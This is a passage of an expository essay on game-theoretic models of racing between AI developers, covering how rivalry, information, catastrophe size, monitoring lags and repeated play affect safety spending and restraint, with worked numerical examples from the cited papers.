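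This is a prisoner's dilemma in which nobody is selfish, so a more public-spirited chief executive would not change A's decision. A chief executive who had less confidence in A's carefulness might well choose restraint.

The figures are invented, but real AI leaders express the same attitude. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that Anthropic has presented itself as the more responsible of the leading AI companies since its founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021. Some other technology leaders resent the suggestion that their companies cannot ensure safety on their own. Amodei writes that Anthropic set out to show that a company could build carefully and still succeed commercially. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, both Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries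 developing very capable AI before authoritarian ones do. These statements are also good for business, so they are only weak evidence of what the leaders privately believe.

Two developers can each have honest reasons to think they are the more careful one, though at most one can be right. Each knows its own intentions and precautions well but mostly sees its rival's products and accidents. The 1903 memo called the advantage from a British railway "defensive" and the advantage from a Russian one "offensive". Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would allow Germany to conquer Britain, while Britain's fleet posed no such danger to Germany. Jervis calls this half correct, because Britain could use its navy to seize German colonies and trade. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a 2022 conference where the American and Chinese defence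 ministers each insisted that the other side was upsetting the status quo over Taiwan.

The result also depends on how large the disagreement is. In the example, A thinks a win by B is 20 percentage points more dangerous than a win of its own. If the gap were only 10 points, with the other assumptions unchanged, A would do best to restrain when B restrains and to race when B races. The developers would then be in a stag hunt, and A would need to be about 67% sure that B would restrain before restraining itself. Below a gap of about 3 points, A would do best to restrain whatever B did, and above about 13 points, it would do best to race whatever B did. A developer with a moderately low opinion of its rival may therefore still restrain, but enough doubt about whether the rival will do the same would lead it to race.

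### Assurance, or a shared estimate of the risk

Developers in a stag hunt need good reason to believe that their rivals will hold back. Verification could provide this assurance if it detects breaches soon enough.

It also helps if a developer loses less by restraining alone. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drove the security dilemma more than anything else. In the stag hunt above, if a lone restrainer got 3 instead of 0, A would need to be only 50% sure that B would restrain, instead of 71%. A payoff above 3 would make joint restraint risk dominant. A developer with a comfortable lead may lose less by restraining alone, because it can slow down, watch, and still recover if a rival does not follow.

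How large the lead has to be is a matter of judgement, though. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the country could tolerate a temporary Soviet lead, but its supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

Talking to the rival may not solve the problem, because even a developer that intends to race gains when its rival restrains (8 instead of 5 in the example), and so has a reason to call for restraint. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that this makes promises hard to rely on in such a game. When the four leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace, all within nine hours by Berkowitz's count, no one could tell from their statements alone which of them meant it.

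Baliga and Sjöström are more hopeful about talk than Acharya and Ramsay, who find that it often fails. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, fairly tough leaders care most about knowing what the rival will do, so they announce that they will arm, which settles the question. Because some leaders say this, a rival can learn something from another leader's peaceful message. If leaders who would arm regardless are rare enough, talk can reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost nothing. The main difference is that Baliga and Sjöström's leaders are unsure about each other's character, while Acharya and Ramsay's are unsure about the situation both face. A frank conversation may therefore reassure one developer about another's motives, but do less if both are unsure how much they would gain by breaking away.

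The historical record is mixed as well. Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but Germany refused. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's, but Hitler had no intention of keeping the agreement. In 1963, however, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a successful treaty limiting nuclear tests.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want developers and states to stop treating a race as inevitable, because one side's racing persuades the other that it has to race too. They start with a prisoner's dilemma and lower the payoff of a joint race, because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff of racing alone, because being first may not bring lasting dominance. A lone racer then gets 3, the same as under joint restraint, so they conclude that racing is no longer dominant. But a joint race still gives each side 1, while restraining alone gives 0, so the slightest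 doubt that the rival will hold back would make racing the better choice. Their case therefore depends heavily on the cooperation and deterrence they recommend to keep rivals from racing.

This assurance would not help two developers who each think the other is much more dangerous. In the worked case, A races even if it is certain that B will restrain. A shared estimate of the risk would help. Suppose A and B agree on the midpoint of their estimates, so that a win by either carries a 20% risk if the winner restrained and 25% if it raced. If B restrains, A now raises the risk from 20% to 24% by racing. If B races, A raises it from 24% to 25% by racing too. The same is true for B, so both do best to restrain.

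A and B could avoid a race without agreeing that they are equally careful. If B came to accept A's figures, B would hold back regardless of what A did, and A would go ahead alone at an 18% risk, the lowest in the table. This works only because neither cares who wins, whereas a real company that accepted its rival was safer would also have to accept losing the business.

Outside evaluators could bring estimates closer together if rivals trust their findings. OpenAI has joined Anthropic in promising them employee-like access, which Huamani says would include offices, badges and company laptops. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators among the principles that Amodei proposes for legislation. Embedded evaluators can compare how two companies test and contain their models, but they will find it harder to settle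 how dangerous a well-run project would be. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If a developer fears a rival mainly because of the government behind it, a safety audit is unlikely to change its estimate much.

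## How does a race make safety costly?

A developer usually has to decide how much to put into safety, including how many weeks to spend testing a model, how many researchers to assign to safety work, and how much computing power to hold back from the next training run. Several researchers have modelled races in which each developer chooses a level of care. In these models, safety suffers even if all the developers trust their rivals' motives and recognise the danger, because taking more care lowers a developer's chance of finishing first.

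### A race in which care costs points

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model of this race that much later work builds on. Several developers compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

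A developer values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures its hostility to a rival's win. If e is 0, the developer doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Skipping every precaution gains a developer one point. That could easily decide a race where capabilities range from 0 to 1, but would rarely decide one where they range from 0 to 10.

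In the easiest case to solve, nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work.

Suppose two developers, A and B, both start with a safety level of 0.9, with μ at 1 and hostility at 0.8. Each has a 50% chance of winning. A considers lowering its safety level to 0.89.

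- The trim raises A's chance of winning by one percentage point. A's own win is worth 0.9 to it and B's win is worth 0.18, so the extra point is worth 0.0072.
- The trim also makes A's AI 1 point more likely to cause a disaster, but this matters only if A wins. The cost is therefore half of 0.01, or 0.005.

A trims its safety level, and B does the same for the same reason. As safety falls, winning becomes less attractive because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. The gain from trimming further shrinks until it equals the loss from the added risk. Both developers then stop at a safety level of 0.625, where the chance of disaster is 37.5%.

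Each developer still wins half the time, so neither has gained an advantage. But each can now expect only 0.375, compared with 0.6 (half of 1 plus half of 0.2) under total safety.

With n developers, the equilibrium safety level is s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Two developers choose total safety if hostility, e, falls from 0.8 to 0.4, or if μ rises to 2. With five developers and the original numbers, however, safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. Developer A now expects to win only one time in five, so it cares less about the danger in its own AI, while cutting safety still improves its chance of winning by as much as before.

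On this basis, Armstrong and colleagues suggested that developers could reduce hostility by sharing discoveries or merging projects, and that funders could favour technical approaches in which developers gain little by cutting corners.

### What developers know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for developers who know their own capability, and for developers who know everyone's. For two developers with hostility at 0.8, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

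| What each developer knows | Capabilities from 0 to 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 37.5% | 0% |
| Only its own | 63% | 27% |
| Everyone's | 59% | 35% |

A developer that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. When capabilities run from 0 to 1, a developer with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and one with 0.3 chooses about 0.17. The danger comes from races in which every developer happens to be weak, because then even the winner has chosen a low level of safety.

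When everyone's capability is known, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so close races are more dangerous. Suppose A leads B by 0.4 points. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, B would have to cut its own to just under 0.1 to overtake. Winning that way would be worth about 0.1 to B, the same as losing (a fifth of 0.5), so B lets A win. If A chose 0.6, B could overtake with a level just under 0.2 and would do better than by losing. A therefore stays at 0.5. With a lead of 0.8 or more, A could choose total safety.

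Ignorance is the safest condition in both columns, which is why Armstrong and colleagues write of a "curse of too much information". Shared knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when capability matters a lot, but it can be safer when capability matters little and hostility is moderate.

In this race, even the smallest lead in the score guarantees a win, which is a rather extreme assumption. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes it. In its model, two states compete and the one with the higher score is more likely to win, but not certain to. How much more likely depends on what the paper calls the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 points gives a state about a 52% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 73% if it is 10, and more than 99% if it is 50.

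More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because skipping a precaution improves the odds of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether it is harmful for states to know each other's capabilities. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the harm from close races outweighs the benefit only when decisiveness is high. When it is lower, states that know each other's capabilities run less risk than states that know only their own.

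Better information might have slowed the race to build the atomic bomb. The United States put speed first partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the technology improves on an existing one, and less so when developers have to search through many ideas for one that works. By that standard, an AI race is more decisive when progress comes mainly from enlarging systems that everyone already knows how to build. In that case, an exact public ranking of the leading developers could do harm.

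The information in these models is about how capable a rival is. Developers in a stag hunt need to know whether the rival is holding back, so the models are no argument against checking whether rivals keep their promises. An outside evaluator with an office inside a company could learn both, so it would matter which one the evaluator disclosed.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's carelessness contribute to the risk, along with the winner's. The larger the loser's contribution, the more dangerous the race becomes. Each state can then leave some of the work of preventing a disaster to the other, as in a collective action problem.

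### Do more rivals always make it worse?

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. If the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms split them, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

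A firm's safety work helps it only if its own AGI comes first. Suppose a safety measure lowers the chance that a firm's AGI causes a catastrophe by 10 percentage points. If the firm has a 50% chance of finishing first, the measure lowers the overall risk by 5 points. If it has a 20% chance, the measure lowers the overall risk by only 2 points but slows the firm just as much.

But the effect of extra rivals depends on whose carelessness can cause the disaster. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year earlier by one of the same economists, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It assumes that every developer ends up with a product, that more powerful products are more likely to win, and that a catastrophe follows if any product's power exceeds an unknown threshold. The risk then depends only on the least careful developer. Anyone more careful than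 that gives up some chance of winning without making the world safer, so all the developers settle on the same level of care. The level they can sustain depends only on the developer that values winning most.

This limits what a company can achieve by putting a cautious person in charge. Even replacing every chief executive except the most reckless one would leave the range of possible equilibria unchanged. More care could become possible for everybody if the most reckless one were replaced.

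In Polborn's model, two is the worst number of rivals, at least when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. In the simplest version of the contest, if one of two equal developers makes its product 10% more powerful, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52.4%. If one of ten equal developers does so, its chance rises from 10% to about 10.9%. The added danger is the same in both cases, so a developer in the larger group has less reason to be reckless.

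Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and this explains most of the difference. In their race, a developer with more rivals is less concerned about its own risk because it will probably lose, whereas in Polborn's, that risk counts in full whether or not the developer wins. Polborn also assumes that the same danger threshold applies to every developer, which leaves out the possibility that they make different mistakes. Neither model fits AI closely, because AI systems can do damage without being the most advanced, and companies do make different mistakes.

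Armstrong and colleagues found an exception in which extra developers reduce the danger. This happens when developers know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak developer that took risks. With capabilities from 0 to 10 and hostility at 0.8, the chance of disaster falls from about 1.1% with two developers to 0.2% with five.

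Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it also raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each has room to pursue both AGI and safety. Limiting computing power could therefore make an industry with few firms less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

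### How much of the pressure comes from the prize?

A developer might hurry because it is impatient, because other people bear most of the risk, or because it wants to beat its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies these motives in a model of three developers. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time before each new level of capability.

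Gan calculates how much safer a month's delay would have to make the world before a developer accepted it. For a developer in the race, the answer is that the delay must raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 8.3% of its current value, for example from 25% to about 27%. That hurdle has three parts:

- Discounting accounts for 0.25 points, because a payoff that arrives a month later is worth slightly less.
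- Harm passed to others accounts for 0.5 points. Each developer counts only its own third of the danger that its speed adds, so it demands three times as large a safety gain to make up for discounting.
- The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points, because a month's delay gives rivals better odds. A developer with a one-year head start over a rival has 2.5 times the rival's chance of winning.

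A common rule that slowed all three equally would leave their odds unchanged, and it would count the whole danger. Only discounting would remain, so the developers jointly would accept a month's delay for a safety gain of 0.25%. The effect on the outcome is very large:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
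| They race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest alone closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between the race and the common rule, or 91% of the gap. But if each developer already counts all the danger it adds, removing the contest closes only the last 27 points, or 39%. The order matters because the effects of the two motives multiply. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger weighs the prize three times as heavily against it. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done last.

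None of these figures measures the motives of real companies. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The 7.5 points are therefore what the contest would have to contribute if developers raced this hard despite this much danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, discounting and harm passed to others would explain the race without any contest. The model also leaves out what developers earn from customers along the way, which might well affect how fast they want to go.

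In these results, requiring every developer to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The drop would be larger, but the developers respond by racing harder, much as drivers with better brakes sometimes go faster. They raise the share they spend on capability from 50% to 75%. Adding a common rule on speed to the same safety spending would lower the chance to about 4%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, would not slow the race.

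If one developer alone kept to the pace of the common rule, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. The developer's two rivals would slow down, but only from 50% to 35%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals may instead speed up after a small act of restraint if the prize is small compared with what every surviving developer keeps.

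Gan also finds that complete openness would work as well as a common rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, so nobody would gain by hurrying. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out. Publishing would also help foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

### Does a bigger catastrophe slow the race?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

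*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) extends this reasoning. Suppose A and B are both ready to deploy an AGI that has a 50% chance of working. The first to deploy loses 1 and, if the AGI works, wins a prize of 12. If it fails, both lose 20.

If A deploys, its expected payoff is 6 from the prize, minus 10 for the possible catastrophe, minus the cost of 1, or −5. If A lets B deploy, it gets no prize and still faces the same possible catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −10. A therefore deploys, even though it would be better off if neither developer deployed.

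If the catastrophe were ten times worse, so that both lost 200, deploying would be worth −95 to A and letting B deploy would be worth −100. The difference would still be 5, because the larger catastrophe lowers both values by the same amount.

In this example, A prefers deploying first to deploying second whenever the prize is worth more than 2, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 22. Tan calls the range between 2 and 22 the "suicide region", because developers in it deploy even though they expect a net loss. If the loss from a catastrophe rises from 20 to 200, the lower limit stays at 2 and the upper limit rises to 202. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which developers race at an expected loss, but doesn't discourage anyone from racing.

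The algebra is correct, but it relies on the strong assumption that if A waits, B will deploy an equally dangerous system instead. Tan states this assumption when comparing the race with a nuclear standoff. In a standoff, holding fire preserves the peace, and the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason to hold fire. But in the AGI race, waiting has "no impact on the likelihood of global catastrophe".

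Suppose instead that A's waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 40%, perhaps because B feels less rushed and tests for longer. With a loss of 20, waiting is worth −8 to A and deploying is still worth −5, so A deploys. With a loss of 200, waiting is worth −80 and deploying −95, so A waits. A switches to waiting once the loss exceeds 50. If waiting lowered the risk by only one percentage point, the loss would have to exceed 500. The size of the loss has no effect on A's choice only if waiting doesn't reduce the risk.

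Waiting could lower the risk because B might not be ready, might fail, or might follow A's example. It also leaves more time for safety research, which in Tan's model raises the chance that an AGI is safe. If developers learned at an invented rate of 5% a month, that chance would be about 45% after a year and 70% after two, so a developer with a year's lead could make the world a good deal safer by spending it on safety research. Tan accepts that a leader could safely wait if reliable monitoring showed that its rival was far behind. But Tan also expects a sprint near the end, when a developer that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. This resembles the close race in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where full knowledge of capabilities does the most harm.

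In that older model, a worse catastrophe makes developers more careful. Hostility is the gap in value between winning and a rival winning, divided by the gap between winning and disaster. If winning is worth 10, a rival's win 2 and a disaster 0, hostility is 0.8. If a disaster is worth −10 instead, hostility falls to 0.4, and the chance of disaster with five developers falls from 75% to 50%. The result differs from Tan's because these developers choose how safe to make their own AI, so they can reduce the risk without dropping out, while Tan's can only deploy or stand aside. Real companies make both kinds of decision, and a grave danger gives them more reason to test thoroughly than to drop out and leave development to someone else.

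The wartime physicists faced something like Tan's choice. Some of them feared that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Polborn recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, said he would not go ahead if the chance of destroying the earth were more than about three in a million. Polborn doubts that anyone could calculate the chance that exactly. Still, if Compton meant it, the size of the catastrophe mattered to him even when the alternative was a German bomb. As it turned out, stopping would also have lowered the risk, since Germany never built a bomb.

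Tan's assumption is most plausible when several developers are close together and any of them would soon do what another declined to do, so that even a leader who cares a great deal about catastrophe has little reason to stand aside. The assumption is least plausible when one developer is well ahead or when rivals watch what it does. By contrast, in a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, where two firms keep adjusting their pace, a high enough risk rules out endless racing. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy too early, but that some may also wait too long in order to learn from their rivals' experiments.

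If A believes B is the less careful developer, a larger potential catastrophe can make A hurry. Suppose A thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of working and B's only 40%. If failure means a loss of 20, A values deploying its own AGI 7 points more than letting B deploy. If the loss is 200, the difference rises to 25 points. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". The same problem arises when each developer thinks it is the careful one, but here it grows with the stakes.

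Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", meaning a serious but limited AI disaster, would slow the race by itself. It might convince developers that the worst outcome is worse than they had thought, but this cancels out. The disaster might also make developers who distrust their rivals go faster. It could still slow the race if it convinced a leader that waiting would help, or if it led governments to change the payoffs.

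Tan proposes two such changes. The first is to make developers post a large sum before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. This cost doesn't cancel out, because only the developer that deploys can lose the money. The sum would have to be twice the loss each developer would suffer in a catastrophe to align private decisions with what is best for the two together. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much against global ruin, though smaller sums would still help, especially against disasters that people would survive.

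The second is to share the prize, so that coming second is not as bad. With a prize of 12 and a loss of 20, the runner-up would have to receive about 48% of the prize for developers to wait as long as they jointly should. With a loss of 200, the runner-up would have to receive nearly half.

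## When can rivals hold back out of self-interest?

Developers decide every few months whether to hold back, so one that breaks restraint this quarter may face a race for years afterwards. That prospect can make restraint worthwhile even for a developer that cares only about itself. Economists developed much of this theory to explain cartels, in which firms keep prices high at their customers' expense, but the same reasoning applies when holding back would protect the public.

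### The threat of a future race

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two developers get 3 each if both show restraint and 1 each if both race, and a developer that races against a restrained rival gets 5. Suppose they play this game every quarter and both follow a trigger strategy, in which each shows restraint until the other races, then races forever. A developer that races first gains 2 that quarter (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later quarter (1 instead of 3).

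Whether this is a good trade depends on how much the developer cares about the future. Let d be the value today of a payoff of 1 next quarter. A loss of 1 in every future quarter is then worth d + d² + d³ and so on, which adds up to d/(1 − d). Dasdan proves that the trigger strategy holds if, for every developer,

G ≤ q × C × d/(1 − d)

G is the developer's one-off gain from breaking restraint, C is how much worse off it is each quarter in a race than under joint restraint, and q is the chance that its rivals notice the breach. For self-interest to sustain restraint, the gain from breaking it must be no larger than the loss the developer can expect from the race that follows.

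In the example, G and C are both 2. If rivals always notice, d has to be at least 0.5. That minimum rises to 0.67 if they notice half the time and to 0.8 if they notice a quarter of the time.

The threat is believable because racing is each developer's best choice once the others race. A harsher threat would not help in this example. A developer can always get at least 1 by racing, and Dasdan shows that in such cases, if the trigger strategy fails, no other punishment based on the same public signal can sustain permanent joint restraint.

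Impatience weakens the threat of a future race, but ordinary impatience seldom weakens it enough to matter. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) calculates that two identical firms can keep up a cartel at any interest rate below 100% per period, and three firms at any rate below 50%. Companies don't face quarterly interest rates that high. But an AI developer could be impatient enough if it believes the race will soon be over. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody will win permanently before next quarter, then d, the weight it gives to next quarter's payoffs, cannot be more than 0.4, and the threat is too weak. If everyone knows which quarter will be the last, the threat disappears. Both developers will race in the last quarter whatever has happened before, so neither can deter a breach in the second-to-last quarter by threatening to race afterwards.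 The same reasoning then applies to each earlier quarter, back to the first.

Late detection also weakens the threat, because a developer gains for longer before its rivals react. If they take a year to find out, the developer gains 2 per quarter for four quarters before it starts to lose 2 per quarter, so d has to be at least 0.84 instead of 0.5. If they take three years, d has to be at least 0.94.

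A developer has less to lose from starting a race if an outsider may start one anyway. Ivaldi and colleagues suppose that in each later period a new firm may enter and force prices down. If the chance of entry is 50%, the two original firms need a d of at least 0.67 to keep cooperating, and if it is 90%, they need at least 0.91. Cooperation is also harder if the newcomer stays and has to join the cartel. Each member then gets a smaller share of the profits from cooperating and could take more business by breaking away, so the required d is 0.67 for three firms and 0.8 for five. Market growth helps by making future profits larger compared with today's, but it also attracts entrants.

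Even when the condition for holding back is met, racing every quarter is still an equilibrium. Ivaldi and colleagues say economic theory offers little help in predicting whether a given industry will cooperate.

### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Rivals may also see a breach where there was none. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel whose members can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls if a member secretly produces more than its share, but it also falls if customers buy less. The members therefore agree to limit their output as long as the market price stays above a trigger price. When the price drops below it, they spend a fixed number of weeks producing as much as they would without a cartel, and then return to the agreement.

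If the trigger price and the length of the price war are set correctly, no cartel member ever cheats. Every price war then starts because demand was low, and the members know this. They still have to go through with it, because if they ignored low prices, each member could again profit by overproducing and blaming weak demand.

In an invented example from Green and Porter, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and a price war lasts ten weeks. The cartel then spends about a fifth of its time in price wars, roughly one a year, even though no member has cheated. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for a cartel of American railways in the 1880s. In this model the price wars hold the cartel together, though economists had usually read them as a sign that a cartel was falling apart.

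The punishment should be no longer than necessary. In a simple version that Ivaldi and colleagues describe, demand sometimes vanishes for a period, and a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand has vanished or its rival has undercut it. If demand vanishes 10% of the time and d is 0.9, a price war of two periods deters cheating, but one period is too short. If demand vanishes more than half the time, even an endless price war would not deter it.

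AI developers who agreed to go slower would face the same problem. If a rival released a surprisingly good model, the others might not know whether it had broken the agreement or found a clever method that the agreement allowed. Cheating would be safe if they never reacted, but if they reacted by racing for ten weeks, they would sometimes be responding to an honest discovery. The damage would also last longer than in a cartel, because prices recover after a price war but the capabilities built during a race remain. Green and Porter also assume a stable industry in which firms choose only how much to produce, which describes AI poorly.

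### Two firms and a safety threshold

In these games, the payoffs are the same every quarter, no matter how far the technology has advanced. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which the danger depends on how far capability is ahead of safety.

Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, representing things like the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above this threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the rate at which disasters arrive, stays constant or increases as the frontier moves further above the threshold.

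A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Suppose the return to a firm's own capability is 2 and the effect of its rival's capability is 1. One more unit of its own capability then multiplies its profit by about 7.4, and one more unit of its rival's divides it by about 2.7. Suppose also that g is 0.5 and that the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3 per unit of time. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for AI.

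The firms are pacing when both move at speed 0.5, exactly on the threshold. Each firm's profit then grows at a rate of 0.5 (2 × 0.5 from its own progress, minus 1 × 0.5 from its rival's), with no risk of disaster. For each unit of current profit, pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.40.

If both developers race, profit grows at a rate of 1, but a disaster may end it. A constant hazard, or rate of disaster, has the same effect as a higher discount rate. With a discount rate of 3, racing is therefore worth 1/(3 − 1 + hazard), which is about 0.43 if the hazard is 0.3 and 0.34 if it is 0.9. When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh summarise the changing hazard as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

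The possible outcomes depend on whether the effective hazard is below 0.5, between 0.5 and 1.0, or above 1.0.

| Effective hazard | Value of pacing | Value of racing | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.38 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing, but not universal racing |

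Below 0.5, the extra growth from racing outweighs the danger. An agreement to pace would not last, because either firm could race alone and do at least as well as in a joint race. The frontier moves no faster with two racers than with one, so the danger would be the same, and the lone racer would also have a lead. Both firms would rather race than pace, so this is not a failure to coordinate. The public might well prefer pacing, because these firms count a disaster only as a loss of their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took the wider harm into account.

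### Why both firms may race when they prefer to pace

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would rather have 0.40 from pacing than 0.34 from racing. Suppose they start level on the threshold, the hazard above it is constant, and each has to choose once and for all. Their payoffs would be:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.26, 0.42 |
| A races | 0.42, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.34 |

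If the firms could not respond to each other, both would race, because this is a prisoner's dilemma. But in the model they can see each other and change speed at any time. Suppose A expects B to pace for as long as A does, and to race as soon as A races. A then cannot get the 0.42 from racing alone for long, so it paces, because it gets 0.40 if both pace and 0.34 if both race.

Now suppose A expects B to race no matter what A does. If A slows down, B sets the frontier, and A faces the same danger with lower profits. A would get 0.26 by slowing down and 0.34 by racing, so it races too. B reasons the same way, and both end up with the outcome they like less.

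A firm with a small lead has a slightly better reason to slow down, because it can keep the frontier on the threshold until its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which A is on the threshold and B is 0.1 units behind. A gets 0.3396 if it paces until B draws level and then races, but 0.3448 if it races from the start, so the brief period of safety is not quite worth the lost lead.

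The leader benefits from slowing down when the hazard is above 1.0. By pacing instead of racing, it gives up profit growth at a rate of 1.0 (half a unit of speed times the return of 2) and avoids a larger hazard. A leader would therefore slow down for a while even against a rival that never does, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium.

When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1.0, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races to catch up. If the frontier is on the threshold, the leader paces until the other firm draws level, and then both pace. Neither firm needs to remember who broke the agreement. A trigger strategy, in which any breach leads to racing forever, also works in this range, as long as the hazard never rises above 1.0.

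Pacing also has to begin early enough. Models that are already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so waiting for safety to catch up means giving up growth while the risk continues. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms would rather race than wait if they are more than about 0.06 units above the threshold. If AI capabilities are already well ahead of safety, there is less reason to hope for voluntary pacing than the threshold case suggests.

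Greater danger makes pacing easier in this model. Tan's claim that a shared catastrophe cancels out doesn't apply here, because pacing together removes the danger and one firm's choice can change what the other does. Faster progress on safety also helps, because the firms then give up less speed. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 would lower the hazard cutoffs from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

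AI developers often have internal models that outsiders have not seen. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it. Rivals learn about a model only when its developer deploys it, which is also when it begins to affect profits and risk. The delay is thus a monitoring lag, the time between a developer breaking restraint and its rivals finding out.

During the lag, a firm can race while its rival still paces. The rival starts racing when it finds out, but by then the cheat has a lead that it can keep. With a hazard between 0.5 and 1.0, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. For the same example, with a constant hazard above the threshold, their formula gives these limits:

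| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 units of time |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

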